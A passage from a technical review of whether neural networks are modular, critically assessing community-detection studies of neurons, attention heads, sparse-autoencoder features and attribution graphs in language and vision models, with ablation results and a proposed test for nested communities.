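A third of the edge weight now runs between the two groups, although the signals are as independent as before.

A neuron graph without modules is therefore evidence that the network's functions are not split among separate groups of neurons, but only weak evidence that those functions are inseparable. The evidence for inseparability is stronger in networks like the softplus ones, where functions did align with neurons, than in tanh networks. It is very weak if the graph's nodes are coordinates of the residual stream.

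Replacing neurons with rotated directions makes connections harder to measure. The weights specify how neurons connect, but they do not directly specify how rotated directions influence each other, because each direction passes through many neurons and their nonlinear functions. Researchers would have to measure those links from activity or interventions, so neurons are the more convenient starting point for MLPs. If researchers find no modules among the neurons and can name two jobs to compare, a trained rotation or linear map is a sensible next test. If nobody knows which jobs to look for, researchers have to define the nodes another way, such as by using the features of a sparse autoencoder.

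## Communities of neurons and attention heads in language models

Han and colleagues started with named tasks and searched for the neurons each one needs. Researchers can also start with a graph, use it to propose groups of components, and then find out what each group does. This can reveal functions that nobody thought to look for. Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried this approach on the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

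### From ten million prompts to candidate communities

The search had four steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million prompts, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. Add about 500,000 prompts that target behaviours already known to rely on few neurons.
2. Build the co-attribution graph described earlier, which links neurons that are among the five most influential in their layers on the same prompts more often than chance predicts. Leave out the last two layers, where the important neurons seem to be more numerous.
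3. Divide the graph with Leiden at six resolutions.
4. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Keep communities of up to 128 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues checked the attribution score against neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had already linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

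### Three tests by ablation

The tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the original distribution and *q* the new one,

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *p*(*t*) ln [*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)],

where the sum runs over all tokens *t*. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes, and it has no upper limit. If the model was almost certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that this token's probability fell to about 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it fell to about 50%.

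For a given prompt and set of layers, a community has to pass three tests:

- **Necessity:** setting the community's neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

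The third test is included because a community might only cancel the effect of other neurons in the same layers. Removing the community would then disrupt the prediction, even though the model could do without those layers altogether.

Shilov and colleagues tried every unbroken stretch of a community's list of layers, and the community could pass on any one of them. A community with neurons in six layers therefore had 21 chances to pass on each prompt. With thousands of communities, some will pass by luck, so the results need a random baseline.

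### How many prompts the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if at least one community passes all three tests on it. They used about 8.9 million new prompts.

| Requirement | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least 1 layer, with no more than 16 neurons in the community | 6.7% |
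| At least 8 layers, with no more than 16 neurons in the community | 2.5% |

The random baseline is about 3%. It comes from a separate run that built its graph from one million prompts, in which the real communities explained 9.94% and the shuffled ones 2.91%. The researchers made the shuffled communities by swapping neurons between communities within each layer, so each community kept its size and layers and still consisted of neurons that matter on some prompts. This makes the baseline much stricter than one using arbitrary neurons. The baseline covers only the one-layer requirement, so the chance level for four or twelve layers is unknown, though probably lower.

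A prompt counts as "explained" even if a community accounts for the MLP neurons in just one of the model's 32 layers, with attention and all the other layers left intact. The 10.3% figure is therefore not the share of predictions that anyone fully understands. It is also not an upper limit, because the method misses groups that work across several tokens and assigns each neuron to only one community at each resolution.

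In the one-million-prompt run, communities of neurons chosen by gradients alone explained 6.31% of prompts. Those chosen by activations alone explained 2.72%, slightly less than the shuffled baseline, so neurons that are strongly active together are often not the ones that determine the prediction.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes Llama predict, after "an", a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. When the researchers ablated six of the community's neurons, the top prediction became "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

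The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". It therefore seems to do little besides handle "an", but it might handle only some uses of the word. To find out, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. They tested the six members in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, one in each layer. These layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, four of which are always on. The model originally gave its top token an average probability of 0.57.

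| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ablating six random neurons changed most predictions very little, but this is an easy comparison, since few neurons matter on any one prompt.

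Surprisingly, removing the six neurons does more damage than removing almost all of the 86,016 neurons. Perhaps the other neurons still promote words that suit the meaning, such as "crucial", and nothing is left to favour words that begin with a vowel. Removing the community makes little difference in common expressions such as "to give you an example".

The researchers then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. For each subset, they kept its neurons and the always-on neurons, and ablated every other MLP neuron in the six layers.

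| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons changes almost nothing, even though the neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect by itself. Anyone who ablated them one at a time would probably conclude that none of them mattered, and editing just one would leave the behaviour in place. Shilov and colleagues compare the arrangement to weighted voting.

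Some communities are less redundant. One community of seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the text, and removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises its average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the other communities do

These are some of the other communities that Shilov and colleagues describe, with the model's top prediction before and after ablation:

| Function | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Before | After |
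|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
| Multiply | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Choose the ending of an ordinal number | 21 | 9 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd (1.00) | th (0.99) |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | 5 | "farmers often come together to help" | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |
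| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |

The researchers had a language model classify the 5,281 communities that explained at least ten prompts at γ = 256. Of these, 42.3% concerned common phrases and 19.5% suppressed a particular token. Only 2.9% concerned grammar, but they accounted for 15.3% of the explained prompts because grammatical choices come up often. Communities for retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying, accounted for 2.9% of the explained prompts, or less than 0.2% of all prompts. Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be inaccurate. If they are roughly right, the method mostly finds small mechanisms for choosing words and reveals little about how Llama reasons.

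The researchers suggest that a few neurons may specialize in a task during training when the task is common and needs an exact answer, but they did not test this. Their method also finds common tasks more easily.

### Six resolutions without a hierarchy

The results for Llama are evidence of communities but not of hierarchical modularity, because Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden separately at each resolution and pooled the communities. Communities from the best single resolution explained 5.7% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for all six resolutions together, so different resolutions yield different useful groups.

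A coarse division might explain prompts that a finer one misses, whether or not the fine groups nest inside the coarse ones. Suppose the fine division finds the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. A coarse division into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} would keep each pair whole, while one into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} would split them all.

Checking whether the fine communities fall inside coarse ones would require dropping the 128-neuron limit, since communities at the upper levels of a hierarchy could easily be larger. The levels should also make functional sense. For example, the "an" community and the "is or are" community might both lie inside a larger group whose removal disrupts grammatical agreement in general, though Shilov and colleagues report no such group.

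### A graph of GPT-2's attention heads

Wang looked for communities of attention heads in GPT-2 small using only the model's weights. Wang's graph links two heads if at least one of the three channels between them (queries, keys or values) is unusually strong, and weights each link by the number of such channels. Of the model's 144 heads, 133 form a single connected piece with 717 links.

Louvain divided these 133 heads into five communities, of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with *Q* = 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the communities are not simply blocks of adjacent layers. They are fairly stable across ten random seeds. Nine runs produced five communities and one produced six. The adjusted Rand index between the first partition and the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67.

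Wang tested individual links against chance, but did not compare *Q* with a null model. The approximation by Guimerà and colleagues gives a rough idea of the chance level. The heads have an average of 10.8 links each, so a random graph of this size could reach

*Q*<sub>max</sub> ≈ (1 − 2/√133) (2/10.8)<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ 0.27.

The actual score is barely higher. The approximation ignores the link weights, the heads' unequal numbers of links and the lack of links within a layer. A proper test would therefore mean rewiring this graph and running Louvain again. Until someone does that, *Q* = 0.283 is not good evidence that the head graph is modular.

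The communities' contents are more convincing. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, as in the "Ada Lovelace" example. Wang identified GPT-2's five strongest induction heads by their behaviour, and in every run all five were in the same community. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, that would happen about once in 440 tries. However, all five heads are in layers 5 to 7, so their similar depth may partly explain the grouping.

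### Removing the induction community

To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first. Wang measured how much of this advantage disappeared after fixing the output of each head in the community at its average, and did the same for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the community.

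| Heads ablated | Number | Copying advantage lost | Random sets (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| A head that attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Remaining heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| All except the five induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Ablating the previous-token head alone causes a loss of only 1.9%, and ablating the 24 remaining heads causes a loss of 13.5%, but ablating them all together causes a loss of 72.9%. As with the neurons for "an", the two groups can partly replace each other. The community therefore includes heads that matter for copying but would look unimportant if tested alone.

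This is strong evidence that one community matters for copying. Wang did not test the other four, so there is no double dissociation. The induction community probably has other functions too, because removing it raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), while removing only the five induction heads raised it by 0.09.

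Wang repeated the test on five more models. The size-matched controls are random heads from outside the community, in any layer.

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying advantage lost | Layer-matched controls | Size-matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
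| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. The result is clear in the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads does nearly as much damage, which Wang treats as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that half of the heads in the layer-matched controls belong to it. The size-matched controls avoid this problem, but a community with 43% of the model's heads is of limited use for studying the model in small pieces.

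Wang reports *Q* only for GPT-2 small, so it is unclear whether head graphs become more or less modular in larger models. Raw scores from larger models would not settle this, because the graphs differ in density. Pythia-2.8B has 115,164 selected channels, which means between 38,000 and 115,000 links between its heads. The same approximation gives a chance level of only 0.04 to 0.08 for that graph, so a *Q* of 0.28, which is unremarkable in GPT-2 small, would be well above chance.

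### Grouping neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, claim to find a hierarchy. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each neuron and each text in a varied set of instructions, they recorded the average size of the neuron's activation, standardised so that neurons are comparable. They then grouped the neurons and texts jointly, so that each module consists of a group of neurons *U<sub>k</sub>* and the group of texts *S<sub>k</sub>* that activate them.

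The method maximises the product of two quantities. The first is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. The second is a balance score for the *K* modules,

*B* = *K* / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> 1/(|*U<sub>k</sub>*| |*S<sub>k</sub>*|),

where |*U<sub>k</sub>*| and |*S<sub>k</sub>*| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module *k*. Starting from an ordinary clustering, the algorithm moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest product, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

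The balance score strongly favours modules of similar size. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two modules with 50 of each give *B* = 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10, *B* is only 198, so the average activation would have to be almost 13 times higher to compensate. The method also assigns every neuron and every text to exactly one module, and the researchers choose the number of modules in advance. The method therefore makes the modules separate and similar in size, however the model itself is organised.

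Yu and colleagues present a chart in which each group of neurons, or module, is most active on its own group of texts. This is expected because the algorithm searched for that pattern, and it could probably find a weaker version in random data. In a more informative test, they trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each module. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the best of five standard clustering methods. The modules therefore carry information about a text's category, but only slightly more than standard clusters do.

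The evidence for a hierarchy comes from dividing the 3-billion-parameter model into 10, 15 and 20 modules. Yu and colleagues named the modules using language-model summaries of the texts that activated them most. The "Algorithmic Programming" module in the 10-module division seems to split into modules such as "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming" in the 20-module division. "Writing" seems to split into creative, formal and professional writing.

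These names go from general to specific topics, but that doesn't show that the specific modules are nested inside the general ones. Dividing any varied collection of texts into more groups tends to give narrower topics. To demonstrate nesting, Yu and colleagues would need to report what fraction of the neurons in the creative-writing module came from the earlier writing module. If the neurons had been reassigned at random among ten equal modules, about 10% would have come from it.

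The neurons in a module also may not have the function its name suggests. Yu and colleagues grouped neurons by the size of their activations and named the modules without ablating them. In Llama, communities based on activation size alone explained few predictions.

### Linking weight matrices through skills

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* takes a much coarser view. Its nodes are whole weight matrices, such as the one that produces the queries in a given layer. The paper calls these matrices "modules", so its "module communities" are groups of matrices. The researchers built the graph for three models of the Llama 2 family, each with about 7 billion parameters:

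1. They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT list the skills that each question requires, such as planning or working memory.
2. They pruned the model separately for each set and recorded what share of each matrix's weights survived. Sets on which pruning changed the accuracy less got more weight.
3. They combined the two results into a skill profile for each matrix, which records how important it is for each skill.
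4. They linked two matrices by multiplying their scores for each skill and adding up the products.

An edge therefore means that two matrices matter for the same skills, whether or not they exchange signals. The communities had significantly different mixes of skills, but this is weak evidence of specialisation because the edges were built from skills. When the researchers grouped the skills instead, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory and language.

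Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, gave a more independent test. The researchers fine-tuned only the community associated with a set of skills, then did the same with a random, equally sized group of matrices. The weights changed more in the matching community, but accuracy was not clearly better. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the best accuracy. The researchers concluded that skills in these models are spread widely and depend on interactions between communities.

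This does not contradict the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A single matrix has millions of weights, so a mechanism with six neurons in six layers would not show up in a graph of matrices. Fine-tuning and ablation also measure different things, because a model may be able to learn a skill in many places even if it currently uses only a few.

The paper describes the communities as hierarchical as well as modular, but the single partition it keeps cannot show nesting.

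| Study | Nodes | Edges | Null model | Causal test | Evidence of nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neurons | How often two neurons matter on the same prompts, beyond chance | Independent neurons for edges; shuffled communities for prompts explained | Ablation for necessity and sufficiency | None; six resolutions pooled |
| Wang | Attention heads | Number of strong channels in the weights | For edges only, not for *Q* | Ablation of one community, with random controls | None; one resolution |
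| Yu and colleagues | MLP neurons and texts | Size of a neuron's activation on a text | None in the main experiments; other clustering methods for comparison | None in the main experiments | Names of modules at three levels of detail |
| *Unraveling the cognitive patterns* | Weight matrices | Similarity of skill profiles | Statistical test of skill mixes | Fine-tuning, with random groups as controls; no clear advantage | None; resolutions merged into one partition |

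## Communities among learned features

In a network with superposition, sparse autoencoder features make better graph nodes than neurons do, because each feature tends to respond to a narrower range of text. Some features also have specific effects on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected features of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose weights pointed to a coherent group of words, then set them to zero one at a time. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the model's score for the matching word more than removing a size-matched control feature did. But only about a quarter of Gemma-2-9B's features met the selection criterion, so the result does not cover most of them.

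The drawback is that the nodes now come from a second network, the sparse autoencoder. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, whether or not the model computes with those features. A module of features might therefore exist only in the autoencoder's dictionary. Neuron communities, like those of Shilov and colleagues, avoid this risk but still have the problems of superposition.

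### Counting which features fire together

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) grouped features by how often they fire in the same block of text. The dictionary had about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 41 active per token. The researchers ran the model on 50,000 documents, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and, for each pair of features, counted the blocks in which both fired.

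To turn the counts into edge weights, they tried five measures. The one that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (*m*<sub>11</sub>*m*<sub>00</sub> − *m*<sub>10</sub>*m*<sub>01</sub>) / √(*m*<sub>1•</sub> *m*<sub>0•</sub> *m*<sub>•1</sub> *m*<sub>•0</sub>).

Here *m*<sub>11</sub> is the number of blocks in which both features fire, *m*<sub>00</sub> the number in which neither fires, *m*<sub>10</sub> the number in which only the first fires, and *m*<sub>01</sub> the number in which only the second fires. A dot in place of a feature's index means that feature may or may not fire, so *m*<sub>1•</sub> counts all the blocks in which the first feature fires.

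Suppose that one feature fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks, another in 80, and both in 40. Then

φ = (40 × 860 − 60 × 40) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920) ≈ 0.39.

If the features were independent, they would both be active in about 8 blocks and φ would be 0. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which the features are both active or both inactive, would be 0.90 in the first case and still 0.84 with independent features, because both are inactive most of the time.

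φ is a flawed measure for finding hierarchy because it understates the links between specific features and general ones. It can reach 1 only if both features fire equally often. If one feature fires in 25% of blocks and another fires in 1%, always alongside the first, their φ is only 0.17.

### Lobes in Gemma

Li and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide this graph into groups they call lobes, after the lobes of the brain. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

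They then asked whether features that fire together also lie together, meaning that their directions in activation space are similar. They tested this in two ways:

- They clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured how much information one partition gives about the other. The null model shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters. The real score was 954 standard deviations above it.
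- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The null model replaced the directions with random ones. The real accuracy was 74 standard deviations above it.

Chance clearly does not explain the match, but these figures do not measure its strength, because null scores barely vary with 16,000 features.

The tests also do not show whether the graph has communities at all, because spectral clustering returns two or three groups from any graph. To check, researchers could repeat the search on a null model in which each feature fires in the same number of blocks, but the blocks are chosen at random. The lobes also depend on the texts, so the same model might not produce a code lobe from a collection without code. Since the researchers did not ablate the lobes, "functional" here means only that the features fire in the same documents.

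The apparent nesting in the split of the English lobe may come from the clustering method. Spectral clustering into three groups adds one eigenvector to those that produced two groups, so some nesting is likely in any graph. Li and colleagues do not report what share of each smaller lobe came from the English one.

Simple text statistics can also provide much of the information that a graph gives about features. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, represented each of 2,048 GPT-2 features as a graph of the tokens that appear near its strong activations, then clustered the features by the similarity of their graphs. On average, 76% of the features in a cluster shared its main type of token, such as letters or punctuation. When they clustered the features by token counts instead, the average was 85%.

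### How the dictionary changes the hierarchy

A larger dictionary may replace one feature for mathematics with separate features for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one dictionary with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". The two would rarely fire on the same token, but many blocks of 256 tokens contain both kinds of word. A graph that links features when they fire on the same token would therefore leave these two unlinked, while one that links features when they fire in the same block would probably link them.

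A larger dictionary can therefore add a level of small modules where a smaller one had single nodes, even though the model has not changed. No dictionary size is obviously correct. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain information missing from smaller ones, but many of the larger dictionaries' features break down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary.

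Feature absorption is more damaging because it can remove the link between a general feature and a specific one. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial data made from four properties. The first was present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. When the properties were independent, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second property (the child) appear only when the first (the parent) was also present. The parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's feature combined the directions of both properties. The autoencoder could then reconstruct these inputs just as well with one active feature instead of two.

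In the co-occurrence graph, the parent and child would have a φ of 0.40 if both features fired whenever their properties were present. After absorption, they never fire together and φ falls to −0.11, so there would be no basis for grouping them in a community search.

The same thing happens in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" supplied the first-letter information. Once they removed the first-letter component from that feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

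*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of absorption. A sparse dictionary solution in which a parent and child feature fire together is unstable, and absorption stabilises it by making the two features mutually exclusive. A token-level graph will therefore tend to hide a hierarchy of concepts that the model may have. A block-level graph should be less affected, because a block containing "short" usually contains other words starting with "s".

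Other dictionaries have the opposite bias. A Matryoshka autoencoder learns nested sets of features. In the version that *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) describes, the first of five sets has to approximate the activations on its own, and each later set reduces the remaining error. Early features are therefore general and later ones specific. *Tree SAE* (2026) also builds hierarchy into the dictionary. Levels found among such features are partly a product of the training method, so tests for them need a control. *HiPACE* (2026) controls its test for parent–child structure by comparing real families of concepts with randomly assembled groups of siblings.

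### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size and type differ if their training starts from different random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. A feature was stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared different types of dictionary, all with 16,384 features:

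| Type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps only the *k* strongest features) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible dictionary reconstructed the activations least accurately. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper drop in stability as *k* increased in a smaller model, Pythia-70m. With three seeds, 64% of features were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256.

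Unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely they fire, and this still harmed the model's predictions much less. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. Training with different seeds seems to produce different axes within a shared space. For example, a feature along the diagonal of a three-dimensional space has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three axes, so it would not match a feature along any one of them, even though the three together span the diagonal.

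This gives some hope for communities, because a group of features might recur even when its members do not. Lim and colleagues found a related clue when they measured how crowded each feature is, using its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. In 82% of pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded. They had expected the reverse, because they thought a crowded region would allow more variation between seeds. When they randomly rotated the dictionaries used for comparison, which destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted stability no better than chance. But crowding measures whether features have similar directions, not whether they co-occur, so a crowded region need not be a community.

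An untrained model is another useful control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score well, so a readable label is not evidence that a feature or a community of features reflects anything the model learned.

### A category tree in a vision model

One can compare features with a known hierarchy instead of building a graph. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this for DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on each of the model's 40 layers and recorded which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes activated each feature. These classes belong to a tree of categories in which, for example, a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi and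 a corgi is a kind of dog.

Each feature has a smallest category that contains all the classes that activate it. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. One feature in layer 24 responded to seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies a category with 59 classes. In layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had full coverage, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

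These results support a hierarchy of general and specific concepts. They are not evidence that smaller groups of features nest inside larger ones, because Olson and colleagues scored each feature separately. The 90 features are also less than 1% of the layer's dictionary. A feature can most easily cover a whole category when the category is small, and members of small categories often look alike, so the whale feature might respond to large grey shapes in water rather than to whales. The study includes no ablations that could show how the model uses these features.

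### Supernodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are closer to the model's computation than co-occurrence graphs because their edges represent influence. Each graph describes a single prompt. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the possible output tokens. An edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another, with attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for that prompt. The features usually come from transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations.

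These graphs are too large to read directly. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, obtained a graph with 1,182 features from Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Researchers therefore group features with similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". A published human annotation of this prompt covers only 21 features, in five supernodes. Annotating a graph fully by hand can take one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Users of the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) still define the clusters themselves.

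A supernode is not necessarily a community, because two features can both respond to "Dallas" and both promote "Austin" without an edge between them. Supernodes are more like the blocks of a block model, which group nodes by the similarity of their connections.

Three recent projects automated the grouping in different ways. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used spectral clustering, with neurons as nodes. It compared neurons by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote, then combined the two similarities with a harmonic mean. Two neurons have to match on both to score highly, since similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand.

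With 64 clusters, the silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean better-separated clusters. Some clusters still had clear effects on the answer to the Dallas question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7%, and ablating one for the names of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. Most of the other clusters had little effect on their own.

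Birardi and Paulo grouped features using fixed rules instead of clustering. They tested each feature on a few related prompts and grouped those that responded to, or seemed to promote, the same word. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state and its capital and amplified those for another. When they amplified the Texas groups, the answer changed to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, compared with 38 when they amplified the human-labelled groups, 6 when they chose the most influential features, and none with random features. On other subjects, the method succeeded in 78% of swaps involving fictional characters and their authors, but only 19% of those involving paintings and their painters.

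Patel and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. Another model then had to pick which of ten features belonged to a given group. It was right 81% of the time for the automatic groups, 67% for human ones and 22% for random ones. In 97 of 100 two-step questions, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Because the method ignores the graph's edges, its success shows that the features have related meanings but does not show whether they form communities.

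All three methods produce a single level of groups, and the groups cover a narrow set of prompts. These results show that groups of components can be useful units for explaining an answer, but not that the whole model is hierarchically modular.

### Communities that would survive a change of dictionary

Some recent work applies community detection to features across many inputs. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Edges in the feature graphs measured how much more often two features were active together than expected by chance. The Leiden algorithm found 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12, many with recognisable themes such as cell division or immune signalling.

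Kendiukhov argues that random co-activation would not give such well-separated communities, but the Leiden algorithm also divides random graphs into communities, so the argument needs a null model. The search used one resolution, and the ablations removed single features rather than whole modules. In the paper's other main result, only 3 of 48 gene-regulating proteins showed the feature responses expected from their known targets. A dictionary's modules can therefore be orderly and reflect which genes are active together, but reveal little about which genes control which.

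No published work appears to have shown that nested communities of features recur in independently trained dictionaries. A convincing test could go as follows:

1. Train several dictionaries on the same activations, with different seeds and at least two sizes. Train another on an untrained copy of the model.
2. Build a co-occurrence graph for each dictionary from the same texts, and search all the graphs over the same range of resolutions. Repeat this on graphs in which each feature keeps its frequency but fires in random blocks.
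3. Match features between dictionaries by their directions and calculate the adjusted Rand index for the matched ones. At every level of the proposed hierarchy, it should be well above the index for the randomised graphs.
4. Ablate whole communities and compare the damage with that from random groups of features that are equally numerous and active. Removing a small community should cause part of the harm that removing its parent does, and spare the rest.

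The third step would leave out features that have no match. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, an average feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, so roughly a quarter of the features would drop out of any one comparison. For these features, researchers could check whether the communities cover the same region of activation space or fire on the same texts.

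## Whether a higher score makes a network easier to interpret or edit

Interpreters look for modules mainly in the hope that a more modular network is easier to understand and change. In a form that an experiment could refute, the claim is that among networks that do the same task equally well, those with a higher modularity score have one or more of these advantages:

- The circuit for a given behaviour is smaller.
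- Explanations of the network's parts predict its behaviour more accurately.
- An edit to one behaviour has fewer side effects on others.

The networks being compared have to perform equally well, since a weaker one may be easier to explain only because it does less. The three advantages also need separate tests, because a circuit could shrink to ten neurons and still be one that nobody can interpret.

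### Arguments for and against

A modular network is easier to search, as in Simon's building. If Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons fell into 100 equal modules that did not interact, an interpreter would need to study only about 1 billion of the 105 billion pairs of neurons. Edits would also be safer, because if no connection leads from one module to another, changing the first does not affect the second's activations, and side effects can arise only where their outputs combine.

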